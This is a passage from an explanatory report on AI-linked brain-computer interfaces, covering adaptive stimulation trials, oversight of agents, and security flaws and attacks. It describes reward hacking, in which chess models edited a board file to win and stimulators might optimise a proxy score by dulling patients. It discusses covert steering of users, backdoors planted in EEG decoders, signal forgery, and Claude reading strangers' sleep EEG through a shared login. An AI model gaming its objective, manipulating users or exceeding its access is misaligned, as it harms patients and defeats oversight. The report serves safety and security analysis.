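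This suits a slow interface well, because a yes-or-no answer needs only one bit of information. The difficulty is checking the agent's work. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. It will get all 20 right only 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰), so about one task in three will contain a mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that users would have to watch constantly for plausible-looking errors and correct them through a narrow channel, which would make users "supervisors rather than beneficiaries". They reply that agents are becoming more reliable, can state how confident they are and can ask when a request is unclear. Those measures should help, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't test such a system with users.

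If the agent asked for approval at every step, the user would lose most of the time it saves. A better approach is to let the agent search, compare and draft freely, but require a definite "yes" before it spends money, contacts someone or deletes anything. The request should include important details, such as the amount and the recipient, because approving "book the taxi" gives little indication of what price the user would accept.

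Approving a plan also doesn't protect the user if the agent misunderstands its surroundings. If it mistakes a real payment page for a test version, it could spend the user's money while following the approved plan exactly. A safer design enforces limits outside the agent, for example by giving it an account that can't make payments above a set amount. The user also needs a stop command that works without relying on the agent.

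Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how often users override or challenge the agent, treating a high rate as a sign of active supervision. This measure is hard to interpret alone, because a high rate may mean that the agent performs badly, and a low rate may mean that it performs well or that objecting takes too much effort. An assessor could tell these cases apart by planting harmless errors in test tasks and counting how many the user catches.

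### Who is responsible for a wrong action

If a BCI sends an insulting message or knocks a hot drink over a carer, one view is that the user is responsible. Bradford Smith accepted responsibility in this way for the replies Grok drafted for him. Holding users responsible is fair when they saw the action coming and could easily have stopped it. It also treats them as full agents, which is valuable for people whom others too often speak for. But holding them responsible for every action would mean blaming them for commands they never gave, including the 3.6 false triggers an hour.

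Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, puts more of the burden on developers. She and her colleagues propose that developers have a fiduciary duty to act in the user's best interests, as a lawyer does to a client or a physician to a patient. According to Scientific American, she is concerned that a chatbot involved in all of a person's communication would shape how that person thinks. Developers are well placed to fulfill this duty because they train the copilot, set its default thresholds and can see errors across many users.

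The duty has limits, whether a court enforces it or, as one proposal suggests, a separate "guardian" AI model checks for breaches. A person's best interests can conflict with their wishes, so a cautious developer might block a rude message or a risky purchase that any able-bodied adult would be free to send or make. A duty to the user also doesn't determine what the developer owes the scalded carer.

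Chen and colleagues list the question of who is accountable when control is shared among the objections to their proposal, and answer with regulation, transparency and continuous human oversight. None of these determines who should compensate the carer. A sensible first step is to ask who could have prevented the particular error.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it | What might change the answer |
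|---|---|---|
| The decoder detected a command the user never gave | The developer | The user knowingly chose a lower threshold for speed |
| Signal drift made the decoder unreliable | Whoever had agreed to maintain it | The user or carer ignored a clear warning |
| The copilot pursued the wrong goal | The copilot's developer | The user saw the mistake and had time to stop it |
| The agent took a harmful step towards a goal the user requested | The agent's provider, or the company that connected it to the BCI | The user approved that exact step |
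| The system did what the user wanted, and it caused harm | The user | The device acted before the user could reconsider |

Applying this to a real accident requires separate records of the user's decoded command, the AI's command and the value of α, because different commands can produce the same movement. Under the blending rule, an arm that stays still at α = 0.5 may have received no command from the user or the AI, or equal commands in opposite directions. If the arm fails to move away from a carer's hand, the first case points to a missing command and the second to an AI that cancelled the user's attempt to avoid the accident.

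## Systems that stimulate the brain or optimise a brain signal

A stimulator's mistakes are harder to notice than a copilot's, because the stimulator acts on the brain itself and can distort the signal that would reveal them. When a copilot misjudges a goal, the user can usually see the cursor or arm move the wrong way.

### Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses, often in the subthalamic nucleus, a small region that helps regulate movement. A conventional stimulator delivers the same pulses all day, but the patient's needs change as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off. A current that suits the patient an hour before a dose may be too strong an hour after it and cause dyskinesia (involuntary writhing or jerking).

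An adaptive stimulator adjusts the current according to beta power, the strength of brain rhythms at 13 to 30 cycles a second. Beta power is abnormally high when patients are off medication and falls as their slowness and stiffness ease, as Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, explain. In the dual-threshold version, a clinician sets two thresholds for beta power (y) and two limits for the current (u). The device then follows a short rule:

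if y is above the upper threshold, raise u towards its upper limit

if y is below the lower threshold, reduce u towards its lower limit

otherwise, leave u as it is

The dual-threshold mode changes the current over 2.5 to 5 minutes, which is fast enough to follow the effects of medication. To avoid reacting to brief noise, it waits until beta power has stayed past a threshold for a set time, normally 1.2 to 2 seconds, according to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*. A single-threshold mode reacts much faster and is meant to shorten bursts of beta activity that last more than half a second.

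The adaptive stimulation devices that patients have taken home follow thresholds set by a clinician and do not learn on their own. This does not match the account in *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, which describes reinforcement learning as the dominant approach in adaptive stimulation.

The first large at-home trial was ADAPT-PD, published as *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). It enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. They kept diaries of their "on-time", the hours each day when their symptoms were under control without troublesome dyskinesia.

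| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People evaluated | 35 | 40 |
| Met the trial's goal | 79 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Did better than on continuous stimulation | 13 people | 22 people |
| Did worse than on continuous stimulation | 16 people | 13 people |

Participants met the trial's modest goal if they lost less than two hours of on-time a day, a cut-off that the researchers adopted after the trial had begun. On average, participants gained about 1.4 hours a day, mainly in dual-threshold mode, but individual results varied widely. Koeglsperger and colleagues say that a gain of about an hour is near the smallest that matters to patients. Starting deep brain stimulation typically adds three to five hours a day.

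All but one of the side effects from stimulation cleared up while clinicians were adjusting the settings, and the device caused no serious harm during the long-term follow-up. However, the analysis left out about a third of those enrolled because they couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or their beta signal was too poor. Participants also knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, which may have influenced their diaries. The trial is good reason to offer adaptive stimulation to people with a steady beta signal, but only weak evidence that it works better than a well-adjusted conventional device.

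### How movement can fool the controller

Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, set up eight patients on a commercial dual-threshold system. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 hemispheres because the thresholds didn't suit the patient's range of beta power. Patients had nearly eight programming visits on average. Side effects during this period included slurred speech, worse dyskinesia and long spells of poor movement in the morning.

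Movement caused a subtler fault, because walking and dyskinesia both create electrical interference that the device can register as beta activity. Suppose the upper threshold is 500 in the device's units, the patient's true beta power is 300, and dyskinesia adds 250. The device measures 550 and raises the current, although the patient needs less stimulation. The stronger current worsens the dyskinesia, which keeps the measurement high.

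The numbers in that example are invented, but Busch and colleagues confirmed in one patient that the rise in beta power during walking came mainly from interference. They moved sensing to the less affected side of the brain, lowered the upper limit on the current, and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before reacting. Across the group, average well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points, and six of the eight patients kept adaptive stimulation. Two had significantly more dyskinesia with it. The patients knew which mode they were using, so expectation may explain some of the improvement.

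### Epilepsy, depression and sleep

Responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy monitors the brain through implanted electrodes and delivers pulses when it detects abnormal electrical activity. Clinicians first set these devices to stop seizures from spreading. According to *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*, they have more recently tended to target abnormal activity between seizures, so the device stimulates often and gradually alters the network that produces the seizures. The main trial was randomised and double-blind, and included 191 adults. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* reports that, in long-term follow-up, the reduction in seizures grew from about 44 per cent after one year to about 75 per cent by the ninth.

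Seizures are also a good outcome for checking the device, because patients and their families can count many of them without its detector. Depression is a harder case. Two large trials of conventional stimulation for depression stopped early when interim results showed no significant advantage over the control groups, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. One proposed explanation is that patients differ too much for the same target and fixed settings to work for all of them.

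A closed loop can be tailored to one person. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes a patient whose depression tracked fast "gamma" activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Whenever this activity appeared, an implant stimulated a different region, and the patient had a rapid and lasting remission. This result comes from only one person, and *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a 2025 review, found only five closed-loop studies of any psychiatric condition, none with more than five participants.

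A larger question is whether the closed loop adds any benefit over stimulation alone. A trial described in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* tests this by giving patients closed-loop stimulation and fixed-schedule pulses in random order, without telling them which they are getting. Even then, patients rate their own mood, and the stimulation may affect their judgment, whereas an examiner can observe a tremor directly.

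Sleep headbands that play sounds in response to EEG have a similar problem measuring their own success. Slow waves in the EEG are a mark of deep sleep, but a sound can also evoke a large slow wave in a sleeping person. If a headband measured its success by counting slow waves, some of the improvement might be the brain's reaction to the sound. A fair test would include nights when the headband recorded without playing sounds, and would compare how alert people were the next day. Users can't supervise the device while they sleep, so they depend on such tests more than someone moving a cursor with brain signals does.

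### When the score improves and the person doesn't

In all of these systems, a controller chooses an action u, the device measures a brain signal y, and a score r(y) represents success. A controller that optimises the score looks for:

the u that makes r(y) as large as possible, where y itself depends on u

This expression does not include the person's welfare. The designer hopes that r(y) is a proxy for it, but the controller receives just as much reward for changing the signal without helping the person.

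Suppose a stimulator treats distress, and its score measures how calm the brain activity looks. Two patterns of stimulation are available:

| Action | Calm score | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the cause of the distress | 0.6 | +2 |
| Dull all of the person's responses | 0.9 | −1 |

An optimiser picks the second action because 0.9 is higher than 0.6. This leaves the person three units worse off than the first action would have, although the device records its best result yet. Asking "Are you distressed?" might not reveal the harm either, since someone with dulled responses could truthfully answer no.

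The designer could add a penalty for dulling. If the device also measured how strongly the person reacts to hearing their name, and dulling halved that reaction, the score for the second action could become r(y) − 0.5k, where k is the weight of the penalty. The optimiser would then choose the first action if k were above 0.6. But this only works for harms that the designer has thought of and can measure.

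This kind of failure requires the link between the score and welfare to break down among the highest-scoring actions, as it does with dulling. A weak link isn't enough. Suppose the score and welfare have a correlation of 0.45 and follow ordinary bell curves. Choosing a setting whose score is two standard deviations above average would still raise expected welfare by 0.9 standard deviations, which is less than half of the apparent gain but not a harm on average. A developer therefore needs to test the settings that the controller is likely to choose, because a good average correlation is weak evidence about them.

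Beta power is about as weakly related to symptoms across patients, explaining 17 to 20 per cent of the variation in severity. Koeglsperger and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show how well beta power follows symptoms from moment to moment within one person, as an adaptive stimulator needs it to.

A study of people whose feet freeze when they walk shows how measuring too few symptoms could mislead. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that stimulation at 60 hertz improved walking and freezing, but left slowness and tremor no better than with the stimulator off. At 140 hertz, both walking and general movement improved. A controller that measured only walking could have selected 60 hertz. In this study, researchers chose the frequencies and noticed the difference because they also measured the other symptoms.

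The right score can also be hard to define. About 45 per cent of patients in ADAPT-PD preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed less on-time with it. They may have valued steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control, which the diary didn't record. Setting a controller to maximise diary hours would have denied these patients the stimulation they preferred, while setting it to maximise preference would have meant worse movement.

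### Brain responses as a training signal for AI

Some researchers use the same kind of score to train a machine. When people notice a mistake, their EEG shows a brief change called an error-related potential. A robot could use this signal as a penalty and learn from someone who can't speak or press a button.

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, did this with live participants. Seven people controlled a simulated robot with hand gestures, and seven controlled a real one. The robot was not programmed with the meanings of the gestures. It tried moving left, right or forward, and received a reward of 1 if the decoder detected no error signal and 0 if it did. The decoder's accuracy, averaged over errors and correct actions, was 91 per cent in simulation and 90 per cent with the real robot. With no other reward, the robot learned which movement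 each gesture called for.

Later work has attempted harder tasks, often using recordings instead of a live observer. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to move a can past obstacles. The reward included 1 − p, where p was the probability, estimated by a decoder from EEG, that a person had perceived an error. By the last phase of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts, compared with none when it was rewarded mainly for finishing the task and 54 per cent with a detailed reward written by engineers. The decoder was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most people. But the EEG had been recorded from 12 people watching a different robot, so the arm's actions could not affect their responses.

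Giving the brain signal more weight doesn't always help. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), the robot's success rate was 0.22 without the signal, 0.37 when its weight was 0.3, and 0.14 when its weight was 0.5. At the highest weight, the robot took more efficient paths and had fewer collisions on average than without the signal, but completed the task less often. The robot may have learned to avoid looking wrong at the expense of finishing the task, but the results varied so much between runs that noise could also explain the pattern.

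Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used light shone through the scalp to track blood oxygen in the brain. Their recordings came from 21 people who had watched or steered a robot. The signal decoded from these recordings sped up learning when the researchers used it to adjust the robot's estimates of how valuable each action was, but had little or no effect when they added it to the reward. The gains shrank when they corrupted the decoder's output, which is good evidence that the brain data contributed. However, the decoder had learned to recognise actions that a near-optimal program would choose, whether or not the person watching approved of them, so a robot trained this way may be learning the engineers' preferences rather than that person's.

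A brain signal can also guide a model without training it. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed pictures from image generators to ten healthy people. A decoder estimated from their EEG whether they were satisfied, with 80.7 per cent accuracy. When it estimated that they weren't, a language model rewrote the prompt and the system drew another picture. With one generator, the proportion of satisfactory images rose from 39 to 80 per cent. But the study compared the final image only with the first. It had no control group to test whether the language model would have improved the pictures just as much by criticising and redrawing them without EEG.

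Repeated attempts also give the decoder more chances to be wrong. If it mistakes dissatisfaction for satisfaction 20 per cent of the time, and the system draws five bad pictures in a row, the chance that it accepts one of them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. This can happen even if the system learns nothing, because it keeps drawing until the person or a decoder error ends the search.

None of these studies reports a system that learned to alter the brain response itself, but this provides little reassurance because the systems had almost no opportunity to do so. The recorded responses could not change, the gesture robot had only three fixed movements available, and the image generator stored no information about what had worked on earlier people.

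A robot that worked beside someone for months would have more opportunity to reduce error signals without making fewer mistakes. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026), a review of 13 studies, describes evidence that boredom and heavy mental workload both weaken error-related potentials. Suppose a robot makes 20 mistakes in 100 actions and the decoder detects 80 per cent of them, giving 16 error signals. A duller routine leads to 30 mistakes, but the observer is so bored that the decoder detects only 40 per cent, or 12. A robot that minimised error signals would adopt the duller routine and make 50 per cent more mistakes. Nobody has shown a robot learning to do this, but all 13 studies took place in laboratories, where sessions end before a robot could exploit the effect of boredom.

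### Could an AI steer someone without their noticing?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that a brain foundation model connected to a BCI and optimised for speed or engagement might learn to nudge the user's moods or choices. The user would not notice, because the model would act within milliseconds on signals outside awareness. Over months or years, the repeated influence would reshape the brain, leaving the person more dependent on the system and easier to influence. Some steps of this argument have much more evidence behind them than others.

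The best-supported step is that AI systems sometimes engage in specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, in which Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues asked AI models to win against a strong chess program. Some models edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces to give themselves a winning position.

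The chess result partly applies to brain stimulation, because an optimiser that can change whatever determines its score may do that instead of the intended task. A stimulator has this access by design, since the brain it changes also produces the signal used to score it. But the chess models could read files, write commands and draw on extensive knowledge of computers. No model has comparable knowledge of one person's brain, so it would have to experiment on that person, and many of its failed attempts would probably be noticeable. The result applies more directly to a language-model agent allowed to change a stimulator's settings or edit its records.

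A model could also push moods or choices towards its own goal. Stimulation can change mood, as the depression case shows, but there that was the purpose of the treatment. The program in Chasnov and colleagues' on-screen game steered people towards its own optimum, though it had no contact with their brains. These findings make steering through a BCI plausible. It remains conjecture that a BCI would learn to steer people to increase engagement, and this would also require a company to set engagement as the goal.

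Whether users would notice is just as uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to choice blindness, in which people overlook a change to something they chose and then give reasons for the altered choice as if they had made it. People in Busch and colleagues' study noticed problems with walking and dyskinesia, and one went back to continuous stimulation because of gait problems. A small, gradual shift in mood would be far harder to detect. Some ADAPT-PD patients preferred a mode with less on-time, but this doesn't settle the matter, because they may have had good reasons that the diary missed. No study covered here has tested whether people can detect a slow change in their own preferences during brain stimulation.

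The claim that stimulation reshapes circuits over time has more support, at least in epilepsy. *Dataset of chronic intracranial EEG of epilepsy patients via responsive neurostimulation system* cites evidence that brain networks reorganise during treatment and that these changes are related to how well patients respond. The growing reduction in seizures over nine years is consistent with this, although improved settings and changes in medication could also have contributed, and patients who benefit are more likely to stay in a study. In Parkinson's disease, researchers have not shown that adaptive stimulation has lasting effects beyond those of continuous stimulation. The epilepsy findings also concern a change that doctors wanted, and harmful rewiring driven by a model's own objective is still conjecture.

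Changes in personality are harder to study than seizures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman whose implant predicted her epileptic seizures. After the company collapsed and the implant was removed, she said it was like "taking away a part of me". Her case is strong evidence that a device can become part of someone's sense of self, but she valued the change, and one case can't show how common it is. Koeglsperger and colleagues list mood, thinking and identity among the ethical concerns about adaptive stimulation. The main outcome in ADAPT-PD was a diary of movement, which would miss most changes in personality. To detect them, a study would need assessments from before the implant and regular interviews with people who know the patient well, since patients may not notice gradual changes in themselves.

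### How much fixed limits protect the patient

Much of this worry applies only weakly to today's adaptive stimulators, which adjust the current within a narrow range. Among the patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation in Busch and colleagues' study, the current could vary by an average of only 0.58 milliamps. In steps of 0.1 milliamps, that gives about seven settings, and a clinician can try them all in one visit. The device also follows a fixed rule and doesn't search for stimulation patterns that improve the beta signal, so it won't discover a harmful one that does.

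Limits do not prevent every fault. The loop between dyskinesia and current can occur entirely within the permitted range, and so can harm that takes months to appear. But because the system has few settings and a simple rule, clinicians can usually find and correct the fault, as Busch and colleagues did.

This protection weakens as the controller gains more choices. If it could also select among 4 electrode contacts, 10 pulse frequencies and 10 pulse widths, the seven settings would become 2,800 combinations, too many for a clinician to test, even without counting the order in which it used them. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes keeping a learning controller inside a pre-approved range of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths, with a clinical review if it goes outside. That would prevent dangerous doses, but it wouldn't stop the controller in the toy example from dulling someone's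 responses if both patterns of stimulation were within the range.

The protection also depends on who or what does the optimising. Koeglsperger and colleagues list automated tuning as a goal for future research. A program that adjusted the thresholds every night to improve a score would be a learning controller, even if the implant still followed the same simple rule during the day. A company could have the same effect without AI by comparing thousands of users and sending out the settings that kept people using the product longest. An assessor should therefore ask what each part of the system, including its software updates, optimises.

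A learning controller for mood calls for the most caution, because it would have many actions to choose from and its results would be hard to check. Its developer should track at least one measure of welfare that the controller never uses, such as a relative's assessment or the patient's ability to do everyday tasks. If the controller's score keeps rising while that measure stays flat or falls, the device should stop learning and return to its last safe settings. The developer should also switch patients between adaptive and fixed stimulation from time to time, with their consent but without telling them which one is on. Fixed stimulation is the safer choice for patients who do no better with the adaptive mode. Koeglsperger and colleagues already recommend it as the default for Parkinson's patients who lack a reliable control signal.

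## Securing the link between brain, device and cloud

An intruder who takes control of a stimulator can cause harm even if the device's software works perfectly. Elsewhere between the brain and the cloud, attackers can deliberately cause errors that also happen by accident, such as false commands or distorted signals, and can time them to do the most harm.

Researchers have found security flaws in consumer headsets and sleep masks. They have shown other attacks only in laboratories. Some of the most frightening attacks, such as deliberately causing a seizure, are still hypothetical.

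| Point in the chain | What an intruder could gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and leads | False brain signals reach the decoder | Laboratory attacks on EEG headsets |
| Wireless link | Copies of recordings, or the power to alter and replay them | Faults in products on sale, and laboratory attacks |
| User's phone or computer | Copies of recordings, through a malicious program | Faults in products on sale |
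| Training data | A hidden trigger inside the decoder | Laboratory attacks |
| Cloud service | Many users' recordings, and perhaps control of their devices | Fault in a product on sale; control of strangers' devices untested |
| Cursor, arm or wheelchair | Commands the user never gave | Laboratory attack on a game |
| Stimulator | Harmful pulses, or none when the patient needs them | Scenario |
| Factory or software update | Altered hardware or software in many units | Scenario for BCIs; cases in other electronics |

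### Faults in headsets on sale

The security company IOActive (2016) warned that EEG technology often lacked encryption, which makes data unreadable without a key, and authentication, which checks who is connecting. *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) reported more than 300 vulnerabilities in headsets and software from Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI. The total is a poor measure of danger, because one vulnerability that leaks recordings can be more serious than dozens that only crash an app.

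Xiao, Jia and colleagues examined NeuroSky's system in *I Can See Your Brain*. An attacker up to 22 metres away could capture a user's brain recordings with radio equipment costing a few hundred dollars, without touching the user's devices. The weakness was in a step that every app relied on, so it affected all 156 BCI apps in NeuroSky's store. All 31 free apps were also vulnerable to at least one attack by a malicious program, although the attacker first had to get that program onto the user's computer. NeuroSky's software didn't check permissions before giving brain data to any program that requested it.

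Emotiv encrypts recordings before sending them to its server, according to *E-MagDiP* (2026). But the neuroethicist Marcello Ienca found in 2018 that most consumer BCIs did not use secure channels to share data. He told Nature in 2025 that he believed this had not changed, though this was his impression and not the result of a new survey.

### The sleep mask and its shared login

In February 2026, an engineer found that he could read strangers' brain activity through a sleep mask he had bought on Kickstarter. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other people's brainwaves* identifies him as Aimilios Hatzistamou. He writes in *My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker* that the mask kept disconnecting, so he asked the AI model Claude to build a replacement for its app.

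The mask communicated through a broker, a server that passes readings from devices to apps and commands from apps to devices. Every copy of the app contained the same login for this broker. When Claude logged in with it, it received data from about 25 active devices, including other people's sleep masks, air quality monitors and sensors that detect whether a room is occupied. Claude recorded a couple of minutes of live EEG from two masks. One wearer seemed to be dreaming and the other in deep sleep.

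The mask also stimulates the muscles around the eyes with electrical pulses. Hatzistamou controlled this function on his own mask and concluded that the shared login would let him control it on strangers' masks too. He does not report trying. His conclusion is plausible, but a broker can let a login read data while blocking its commands, so only the exposure of recordings is certain. He told the company about the fault and did not name the company publicly.

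The app contained a shared login, and the broker did not restrict that login to one person's device. That restriction would have limited the damage from the shared login.

A small calculation shows why sharing a key is so dangerous. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, and each user's copy of the key has a 0.1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. If every user has a different key, thieves will gain access to about 10 accounts. If everyone has the same key, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is:

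1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 per cent

That one theft gives access to all 10,000 accounts. The sleep mask was an even easier target because anyone could download the app that contained the login. Even with separate keys, an intruder who took over the broker could have reached every device connected to it.

### The FocusCalm investigation

Hunterbrook Media's *BrainCo*, a September 2025 investigation into BrainCo's consumer EEG headband, FocusCalm, alleged that the company had probably collected brain data from athletes and schoolchildren. The investigation concerns how the company handled recordings and does not show that anyone broke in. BrainCo replied that EEG data stay on the user's device and that its app deletes them after each use.

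The evidence conflicts on whether raw EEG leaves the user's device. BrainCo's general privacy policy lists raw EEG among the data it collects, while FocusCalm's revised policy allows only calculated scores to leave the device. Riccardo Ceccarelli, a sports doctor who trains racing drivers with the headband, said that every session goes to the cloud, but his statement could fit either policy because a "session" might consist only of scores.

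Hunterbrook also cites instructions for software developers under which an app receives brain data every half second, and a 2020 patent application that describes sending information to cloud servers. Neither proves that brain data were sent to the cloud, because an app can receive data without sending them anywhere and a patent application may describe something the company never built. A former executive also doubted that the headbands collected much useful data. Hunterbrook's investment affiliate held no position related to the article when it was published but could take one later.

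Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out*, a university blog post, calls the case a leak but leaves open whether the allegations are true. An independent test that recorded everything leaving the phone during a session would show what the current app sends, but not what earlier versions sent. Good encryption does not prevent a company from using recordings in lawful but unwelcome ways, which is a separate problem from intrusion.

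### What attackers have done in laboratories

An attacker can interfere with an EEG signal before the headset digitises it. Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, transmitted radio signals that EEG equipment picked up as if they were brain waves. The attack required no access to the data stream and worked on a research headset, an open-source one and a consumer one. It made a virtual keyboard type any character the researchers chose, crashed a drone and produced false meditation readings.

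Encryption alone cannot stop this attack, because the headset would encrypt the false signal. The skull gives implants some protection by weakening outside signals. However, *When Thoughts Go Digital* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley, warns that the long leads and powerful amplifiers of wired implants can be weak points.

An attacker can also interfere by changing the user's surroundings. In *Adversarial Stimuli* (2022), researchers changed what people saw while they used an EEG system, and all participants' control of it worsened (p = 0.0003). The attacker needed influence over the display or the room, but not access to the recordings.

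Once the signal is digital, an attacker on the wireless link may be able to change it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) cites research in which an intruder intercepted data from a consumer EEG device over Bluetooth, modified them and sent them on. A crude way to exploit such access is to add random noise. *E-MagDiP* cites an attack that added noise during recording and reduced the accuracy of EEG analysis by up to 22 per cent.

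Carefully chosen changes can be much smaller. The attack that cut EEGNet's accuracy by 25.7 percentage points in Bindra's tests used the decoder's internal calculations to find the most damaging change. To do this, a real attacker would need a copy of the decoder and access to its input. An attacker without a copy can train a substitute, but this takes a large number of queries to the real decoder, according to the 2021 review. A cloud service can therefore make the attack harder by limiting queries, but storing the decoder unprotected on a phone makes the attack easier because the decoder can be copied.

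Attackers can also plant a backdoor in the decoder during training. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020), Meng, Jiang and colleagues added brief, regular pulses to a small share of the training recordings and gave those recordings the same label. The decoder learned to associate the pulses with that label. The attacker needed access to the training data and, later, to the recording in order to add the pulses again.

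In one task, EEGNet had to detect whether a person had noticed an error. When strong pulses were present, it gave the attacker's chosen answer 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for the baseline. On ordinary recordings its accuracy was 65.3 per cent, against the baseline's 64.8, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the fault. Across two tasks and several decoders, the attack succeeded 81 to 99 per cent of the time with strong pulses and 14 to 65 per cent with weak ones.

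This attack is especially relevant to brain foundation models because they use recordings from many sources, which gives an attacker more places to insert bad data. A hidden trigger in the shared model might also survive in the decoders that developers build from it, though nobody has yet shown this for an implanted BCI. Developers can reduce the risk by tracking the source of each recording and checking how a decoder responds to unusual pulses.

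The most complete demonstration is *NERVE Attacks* (2026), by Zahra Tarkhani and co-authors including Madhavapeddy. They found 17 new attacks on BCIs, ranging from forged brain signals to hidden triggers that look like an eye blink. Madhavapeddy's *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026) describes the team's attack on a game from Cybathlon 2024, a competition for users of assistive technology. Players move a cursor, steer a wheelchair and operate an ice machine with a robotic arm. The researchers took over all three tasks in about 8 seconds by replaying recorded signals or inserting synthetic ones.

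Replay required an earlier recording and access to the wireless link. Forgery required no data from the user, but the attacker still had to get the false signal into the system. The wheelchair and arm were part of a game, so the result shows that the decoder accepted false commands but not that a real wheelchair would have crashed. A physical wheelchair might have collision sensors, so an assessor should test it with them active.

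Another of these attacks shifts the signal by a fraction of a second so that the useful part falls outside the period the decoder analyses. Madhavapeddy knows of no published defence against it. Bindra found that small timing shifts did little damage, but an attacker could still succeed with a larger shift or against a more sensitive decoder.

AI has also reduced the skill attackers need. Madhavapeddy reports that language models readily supply the biological details for a forged signal, so an attacker no longer needs to know neuroscience. Claude did most of the sleep mask work in one 30-minute session. Manufacturers can use the same models to look for faults before they sell a device, so a small company now has little excuse for missing a login hidden in its own app.

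### Scenarios without a demonstration

Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, describe "brainjacking", in which an intruder takes over a stimulating implant. Pulses that made large groups of neurons fire together might cause a seizure, which could be fatal. They also suggest that stimulation could make someone more trusting or careless. The biology behind the seizure scenario is well understood, but the intruder would need a suitably placed implant that could deliver the necessary pulses. Reliably changing someone's judgement would be much harder.

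Blocking stimulation requires less knowledge of the brain. In a ransomware attack, criminals disable a system and demand money to restore it. Bagley and colleagues warn that a blocked deep brain stimulator could leave a patient with tremors or seizures. The 2021 review also raises the possibility of false detections draining an epilepsy implant's battery. Ransomware seems the most likely of these scenarios because criminals already profit from it. Bagley and colleagues cite more than 4,700 confirmed attacks across all industries in the first nine months of 2025. Criminals might reach the company's servers first, which would be enough to disable any function that depends on the cloud.

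An intruder could also alter a device before the user receives it. Bagley and colleagues cite intelligence agencies that intercepted network equipment in transit and added monitoring hardware, and access cards that contained a secret way past their security. Neither case involved a BCI, but similar weaknesses have appeared in other implants. According to Xiao and colleagues, US authorities confirmed in 2017 that nearly 465,000 heart implants were open to remote attack. That makes a serious flaw in a brain implant plausible but does not show that any particular model has one.

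### What changes when processing moves onto the device

If the sleep mask had analysed its recordings itself and sent only a sleep report, the broker would have had no live EEG to expose. Large neural networks are difficult to run entirely on a wearable, so some designers split them. The first layers run on the device, and the cloud receives their output instead of the raw recording.

In *Hardware-Assisted Privacy-Preserving Multi-Channel EEG Computational Headwear*, Aziz, Chhaglani and colleagues (2024) tried this with a seizure detector trained on recordings from 33 patients. The detector was 96.25 per cent accurate but missed about one in nine seizure segments. They scored privacy by how little the output resembled the original recording.

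| Part that runs on the wearable | Size | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 4 kB | 0.66 |
| First two layers | 28 kB | 0.70 |
| First four layers | 510 kB | 0.82 |
| First four layers and the next, much larger one | 21 MB | 0.36 |

The last row casts doubt on the score. The fifth layer's output is computed only from the fourth layer's, so it cannot contain more information about the recording, yet by this score privacy is much worse there. The score seems to measure how different two sets of numbers look, but even when they look different, it may be possible to reconstruct one from the other. A better test would have someone try to reconstruct the recording, or identify the patient, from what the cloud receives.

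Processing all the data on the device avoids this problem but has other drawbacks. The battery and chip limit the size of the model, and a general AI agent will usually still need the cloud. The manufacturer also sees less data, so it could miss an attack on hundreds of users that might be obvious from a central server but looks like an isolated odd event on each device. Unless users agree to share their recordings, developers can't use them to improve the decoder or investigate an accident. Someone who steals the device may also get the decoder and any stored recordings.

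### Defences and what they cost

Encryption should cover the link from implant to receiver as well as the link to the cloud. This adds little data. For the illustrative 1,024-channel implant, which sends 512 bytes of spike counts every 50 milliseconds, a 16-byte code that reveals tampering would add about 3 per cent. Each packet also needs a number that the receiver accepts only once, because an attacker can replay an encrypted packet without being able to read it. The greater difficulties are battery power and managing the keys safely for years.

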